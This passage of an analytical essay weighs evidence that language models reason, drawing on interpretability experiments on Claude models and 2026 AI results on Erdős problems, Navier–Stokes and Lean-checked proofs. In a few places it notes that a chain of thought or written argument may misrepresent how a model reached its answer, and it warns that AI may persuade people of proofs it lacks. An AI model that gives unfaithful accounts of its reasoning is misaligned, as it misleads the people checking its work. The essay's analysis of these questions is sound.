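Anthropic published a broader study of its own models in July 2026. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how much a small change in the activations at one layer would affect what the model writes at that point and afterwards, averaged over 1,000 prompts:

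$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the list of activations at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the list at the last layer for the same token or a later one. Multiplying a model's current activations by $J_\ell$ and applying its usual output step gives a ranked list of words. When the model must give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appears among the ranked words in the middle layers, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer.

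The researchers then swapped such words inside the network and left everything else in the activations alone.

| Task | Unwritten word | Replacement | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs on the animal that spins webs | spider | ant | 8 | 6 |
| Opposite of "small", in Chinese | big | long | 大 (big) | 长 (long) |
| Finish a rhyme for "night" | fight | light | coming fight | morning light |

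On 50 questions that each needed one unwritten step, the swap produced the expected new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These are the most systematic results of their kind described here, because the researchers didn't pick out individual successes.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether swapping the code for "spider" changes the answer only because that code already contains a trace of "8". They swapped the answers directly and found that swapping the intermediate word took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, as one would expect if the model uses the word to work out the answer. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 also reached the top of the list in that order as the computation moved through the layers of Opus 4.5.

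The experiment most relevant to benchmarks removed the ten most active words of this kind at every token across a band of layers, while sparing those the model was about to write. With the strongest version, Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on the two-step questions fell almost to zero, but its score on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU hardly changed. On GSM8K, accuracy fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly, presumably because the text could hold the intermediate results.

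So a model can keep a high MMLU score while losing the ability to answer questions like the one about the spider. The score is therefore poor evidence that the model combines facts in unwritten steps. The model may still reason about MMLU questions in some other way that the lens would miss, because the lens finds only concepts that a single token in the vocabulary can express, and the words it lists account for less than 10% of the variation in the activations.

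Gurnee and colleagues compare these representations to a theory of conscious access in the brain, but the results on unwritten steps don't depend on that comparison. Only Anthropic can repeat the experiments on Claude, but the method also works on open models. *J-Space*, an article on the Hugging Face website, reproduces a small example on one.

### Predicting answers nobody has checked

The kind of theory critics want should predict which untested questions a model will get wrong. Nikankin and colleagues tried to explain Llama 3's arithmetic mistakes. On average, they found more relevant heuristics for the problems it got wrong, not fewer as they had expected. But the heuristics gave the right answer slightly less support on those problems. This helps explain the mistakes after the fact, but the difference is too small to predict individual mistakes.

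Researchers are better at predicting the effects of their own interventions. Someone who knows that a model has "spider" among its unwritten words can expect that replacing it with "ant" will change the model's answer from 8 to 6. But 30% of such swaps fail on the larger Claude models, so the account is incomplete. Gurnee and colleagues also say they can't tell in advance whether a given task will depend on these representations.

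Explanations also don't carry over easily from one model to another. The models that Kantamneni and Tegmark studied treat a number such as 47 as a single token. Google's Gemma 2 splits numbers into digits, so it must also have some way of combining the digits. Even one-layer networks trained on modular addition don't all use the method that Nanda and colleagues found. Kantamneni and Tegmark mention that other researchers found a different procedure, nicknamed "Pizza", in some of them. Researchers can therefore find a circuit that accounts for most of a model's behaviour on a task and still disagree about the procedure it carries out.

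Most of the answers that researchers have traced in language models are a single word or number. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers an AIME problem, and none of these studies follows such a solution from beginning to end. We have good explanations of some of the parts, but we can't yet use them to predict how a model will do on a new set of problems.

### Whether heuristics can be reasoning

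A model's use of heuristics doesn't rule out reasoning, because the steps that heuristics supply can still support and cause the answer. For 36 + 59, the sum is close to 92 and ends in 5, so it must be 95. This argument is sound if the estimate is within about five of the true sum. People often check a bill the same way, by estimating the total and looking at the last digit. The school method of addition also depends on a memorised table of single-digit sums.

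The two circuits that complete patterns in logic problems are different because they ignore words such as "if" and "or". Their steps produce the answer without justifying it. Asking whether a model's steps respond to what makes the answer correct is therefore more useful than asking whether the model uses heuristics.

A single heuristic in Llama 3 gives only weak support for an answer, but many together can justify a confident conclusion. Whether combining them counts as reasoning is partly a matter of definition. The range of problems the heuristics cover still matters in practice, because a neuron that recognises answers between 150 and 180 doesn't help with a sum in the millions.

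## What results on unsolved problems add

Many doubts about benchmark scores arise because people already knew the answers, so a model could have seen them in training. Since May 2026, language models have solved several well-known open problems in mathematics, and they can't have memorized those solutions because nobody had found them yet. The successes might still come from a wide search through known methods, and companies rarely say how many other problems their models failed to solve.

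### A conjecture about points in the plane

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. A square grid with neighbouring points 1 apart gives about $2n$ pairs. Erdős found more pairs by picking a longer distance and then shrinking the grid. For example, 12 grid points lie at distance 5 from any point, such as the one 3 steps right and 4 steps up. A large grid therefore has about $6n$ pairs at distance 5, and shrinking it to a fifth of its size makes that distance 1.

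If the distance increases with $n$, the number of pairs can grow like $n^{1+C/\log\log n}$, where $C$ is a constant. The exponent approaches 1 as $n$ grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement can keep the exponent above a fixed number greater than 1, and most experts agreed.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of $n$, some arrangement has at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs, where $\delta$ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014. OpenAI describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model that it had not trained specifically for mathematics.

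Nine mathematicians, including Sawin, published a shorter version of the proof with their comments. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) report in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* that the model produced the mathematics in one go, and that people then improved the write-up with Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Others have since translated the argument into Lean, a programming language for proofs whose checker rejects any step that doesn't follow. The version in *Beyond the Library* (2026) is 14,831 lines long and assumes only two older theorems, so the result now looks secure.

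### How the proof works

One can write a grid point as $a + bi$, where $i$ is the square root of −1. In this number system 5 is no longer prime, because $5 = (2+i)(2-i)$. Dividing one factor by the other gives

$$\frac{2+i}{2-i} = \frac{3+4i}{5}$$

which lies at distance 1 from zero. Adding it to any point gives another point at distance 1. The prime 13 also splits into two factors, $(3+2i)(3-2i)$, and supplies more such numbers. One can choose either factor of each prime, so the choices multiply as one adds primes. Erdős's construction keeps the number system and uses more and more primes.

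OpenAI's model did the reverse. It fixed the set of primes and moved through larger and larger number systems, in which each of those primes splits into more and more pairs of factors. Suppose a number system has size $f$, the construction has $n = A^f$ points, and each point has about $B^f$ others at distance 1. Apart from a factor of 2, the number of pairs is then

$$A^f \times B^f = n^{1 + \log B / \log A}$$

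If $B$ is greater than 1, the exponent stays above 1 no matter how large $f$ gets. With invented values of 1,000,000 for $A$ and 2 for $B$, the exponent would be 1.05.

Keeping $B$ above 1 is difficult because larger number systems usually complicate how numbers factor and how far apart the points lie, which can cancel the gain. But algebraic number theorists have known since the 1960s how to build infinite sequences of systems, called class field towers, in which these complications stay limited. The points start in many dimensions, and the last step keeps only one complex coordinate of each, which places them in a plane. The distances of 1 remain 1 because the numbers that create them have length 1 in every coordinate.

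### What was new and what was borrowed

Mathematicians had already used class field towers to build error-correcting codes and pack spheres, and had counted numbers of length 1 within a fixed number system. Alon and colleagues say the new step was to let the size of the number system grow without limit.

Sawin explains that people would have missed this because the natural first step, replacing Erdős's number system with another fixed one, gives exactly the same bound and so doesn't suggest that the choice of system matters. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had looked for a counterexample using systems of limited size. He had also thought of using growing ones, but found them "very scary" because they are hard to keep track of and often yield nothing useful.

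The proof therefore recombines known methods, but they still had to be adapted to work together. The model used several primes and balanced how many it used against the damage that each additional restriction did to the number system. Alon and colleagues found that a single prime is enough, because a stronger published theorem avoids the trade-off. A model that had retrieved a ready-made argument would probably not have worked through an unnecessary complication. This is some evidence against the idea that the model only did approximate retrieval, although a defender of that idea could say that it retrieved the calculation from a similar proof.

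A valid proof is also better evidence than a numerical answer, because its steps support its conclusion. Here the conclusion also went against most of the literature, so a model that favoured likely text should have tried to prove the conjecture. Arul Shankar, who read the model's chain of thought, reported that it spent most of its effort on counterexamples, trying many ideas quickly and then working methodically once it reached the crucial one. His account makes it plausible that the steps led the model to the conclusion as well as supporting it, though outsiders have only an abridged version of the chain of thought, and a chain of thought can misrepresent how a model reached its answer.

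### Insight or a wide search

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, at first thought the model had proved the conjecture. He was relieved to learn that it had instead found a counterexample, because he could imagine a computer finding one by trying many things and getting lucky.

To make the difference clearer, he suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the hints take $k$ bits to write down, a solver without them could try every possible sequence of hints, so the difficulty is roughly

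$$2^k + t$$

where $t$ is the time the expert needs once the hints are right. With 10 bits there are 1,024 sequences to try, which is feasible. With 60 bits there are more than 10¹⁸. For the unit distance problem, Gowers lists hints such as looking for a counterexample, generalising Erdős's grid, and using a sequence of growing number systems. He suspects that the total is fairly short, though he admits to "speculating wildly".

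If he is right, patient search could explain how the model found the right direction. But an expert must still reconstruct the proof from the hints, and the model did that too. Search therefore explains how the model chose its approach better than it explains how the model carried it out.

Melanie Matchett Wood thinks that a group of suitable experts would have found the counterexample if they had spent as long looking for it as they spent reading the model's solution, but nobody had a reason to assemble such a group. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists Erdős's problems, similarly says that a person would have had to doubt a conjecture that Erdős believed, persist with the number systems, and know the relevant theory. These comments make the solution look less like genius, but they aren't evidence against reasoning, since the experts would have reasoned their way to it.

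### The failures that nobody counts

OpenAI found the unit distance proof while testing its model on a collection of Erdős problems, but its announcement doesn't give the number of problems. In August 2026 the company published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with results from an early version of GPT-6 Astra. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each problem but didn't say how many others it had tried. eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged failures on other major problems, also without giving a number.

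If a model has a 3% chance of solving each of 68 problems, it has an 87% chance of solving at least one, and the developer can announce that one. A model that fails nearly every time can still produce an impressive success, so one such success doesn't show that the model would solve other problems of the same kind.

Selection does much less to weaken the claim that the model *can* solve such a problem, because enough guessing will produce some correct answers to multiple-choice questions but not an 18-page proof. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) treats the unit distance result as an "existence proof" that AI can contribute significantly to research.

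Even the claim that a problem was unsolved needs checking. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, said GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems, but GPT-5 had found existing solutions in the literature that Bloom hadn't known about when he listed the problems as open (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

### Fixed lists of new problems

A better way to measure reliability is to choose the problems in advance and count every failure. For the second round of the First Proof project, mathematicians contributed ten problems that had come up in their own research. According to Nature, the project tested four AI systems on problems that weren't in their training data. Mathematicians refereed the answers blind and rated them on a four-point scale from essentially flawless to rejected (Harvard CMSA, *First Proof, Second Batch*, 2026). Abouzaid and Srivastava (2026) published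 the results in June, along with human solutions and referees' reports, in *First Proof Second Batch*.

Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reported that the best model got six or seven of the ten problems basically right. According to Nature, the systems fell short of top mathematicians. With only ten problems, the margin of error is about 30 percentage points, so the result can't distinguish a fairly weak system from an excellent one. But it shows that success on unpublished problems wasn't limited to a few selected cases. The problems may have been easier than famous open ones, since their contributors had solved them.

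Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, set a harder test. At its request, Bloom chose 68 especially difficult and interesting Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026. Models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with one attempt, $300 of computation and 72 hours of working time. They could use mathematical software and a library of papers dated up to 2022, but not the internet.

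Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts and larger budgets, which brought its total to five. The table counts all of Astra's attempts at those five problems.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success (dollars) |
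|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproof | 2 of 4 | 405 and 1,384 |
| 74 | disproof | 6 of 6 | 47 to 271 |
| 126 | proof | 4 of 4 | 154 to 249 |
| 548 | proof | 1 of 3 | 363 |
| 571 | proof | 1 of 3 | 617 |

Astra solved problems 74 and 126 on every attempt, so those successes weren't luck. It failed in all 172 attempts at the other 63 problems. Three of the five results are proofs, which weakens the suggestion that models succeed only by finding counterexamples by chance.

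The test may underestimate how often Astra can find a proof, because Astra also has to write the proof in Lean. One Lean version of the unit distance proof, which derives everything from first principles, is 1.2 million lines long.

The scores also became outdated quickly. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs. By 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, with many of the solutions coming from that release. Outsiders don't know what those solutions cost or how many attempts failed, so the count isn't comparable with Astra's score of two.

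### Ten thousand agents and the Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million-dollar prize for settling whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly always keeps moving smoothly. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, announced a proof that the fluid's speed can instead grow without limit in a finite time. The proof covers a version of the problem in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

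The group of agents that found it ran about 10,000 copies of an internal model at once. They used roughly 130 billion tokens and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then spent another 17 hours on the Lean version. People at OpenAI chose the problem, assigned versions of it to different groups, and moved more agents to it after a success on a related problem. They also used Codex to pass the best ideas from one group to another. Like other scores of whole systems, the result should be credited to the models, tools and people together.

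The agents searched widely, but they can't have searched blindly. Even if each token had tested a complete proof, 130 billion tokens would be enough to try every combination of only about 37 yes-or-no choices, since 2³⁷ is about 137 billion. A long proof contains far more choices than that, so the agents must have been very good at picking promising steps. Having a checker doesn't explain how they picked them.

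The agents also built on other people's work. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the strategy to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who combined infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved solution, so that the total reached infinite speed. Their method required an outside force that wasn't smooth, and the agents' contribution was to make that force smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

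Unpublished work raises a further doubt about novelty. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on related equations and kept drafts in Codex. Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had drawn on them. OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen the work before its release, but initially said it couldn't rule out that de-identified usage data had helped improve its models. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, OpenAI later said an internal investigation had shown that Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced the system. No outsider appears to have confirmed this. In any case, the two teams proved different results.

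### What a Lean check confirms

If Lean accepts a proof, and the statement at the top of the file is the intended one, the theorem is almost certainly true, but the argument in an accompanying paper may still be wrong. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrated this with a school-level example. They gave ChatGPT a proof that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x$ is at least −1, which relied on the wrong factors, $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, and asked for the same argument in Lean. ChatGPT returned a valid proof with the right factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$.

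Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work. At one point OpenAI's paper claims to control a function using four extra derivatives, while the Lean code needs five and uses a different argument. They don't claim that the paper is wrong. In Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen says he thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

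The mismatch resembles an unfaithful chain of thought, since the argument in the paper may not be the one Lean checked. This makes the paper poor evidence of how the system found the proof Lean checked, but it doesn't weaken the case that the system can construct valid proofs.

The Clay Mathematics Institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that it would not rush its review. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge claimed a stronger result with no outside force, but they hadn't released a data file that others need in order to check the result.

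On the same day, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with Anthropic's Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the organisation that develops Lean and the one that supports its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that Alpöge chose the approach and Claude supplied key steps that he says he doesn't yet fully understand. If he couldn't have supplied those steps himself, human help can't explain how Claude produced them.

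### Problems without a checker

A checker makes an unreliable system much more useful, because it can pick out the rare valid proof from many attempts. If a model succeeds 1% of the time, someone who runs it 500 times without a checker has to find about five correct proofs among 500 confidently worded arguments. Wood warns that it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to find a correct one.

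In October 2026, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory has a sound mathematical basis, which is part of another of the Clay institute's prize problems. The company has withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists examines it. Until others can read the proof, the claim adds nothing to the case that models reason.

Most scientific questions have no equivalent of Lean. Press reports in autumn 2026 described a test at Carnegie Mellon University in which nine AI agents worked on 15 open scientific problems and produced 135 papers. None met all the requirements. This standard is strict, but if each paper had an 80% chance of meeting each of ten independent requirements, about 14 of the 135 (11%) would still meet all ten. A result of zero therefore suggests a more serious weakness.

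That result is a reason not to infer general scientific ability from success in mathematics. Mathematics has a further advantage because developers can train models on problems whose answers a program can check. But the lack of such a checker in other fields may not explain the whole difference, because OpenAI produced its Navier–Stokes proof with a model that outsiders couldn't use and a budget that one OpenAI researcher estimated at several million dollars.
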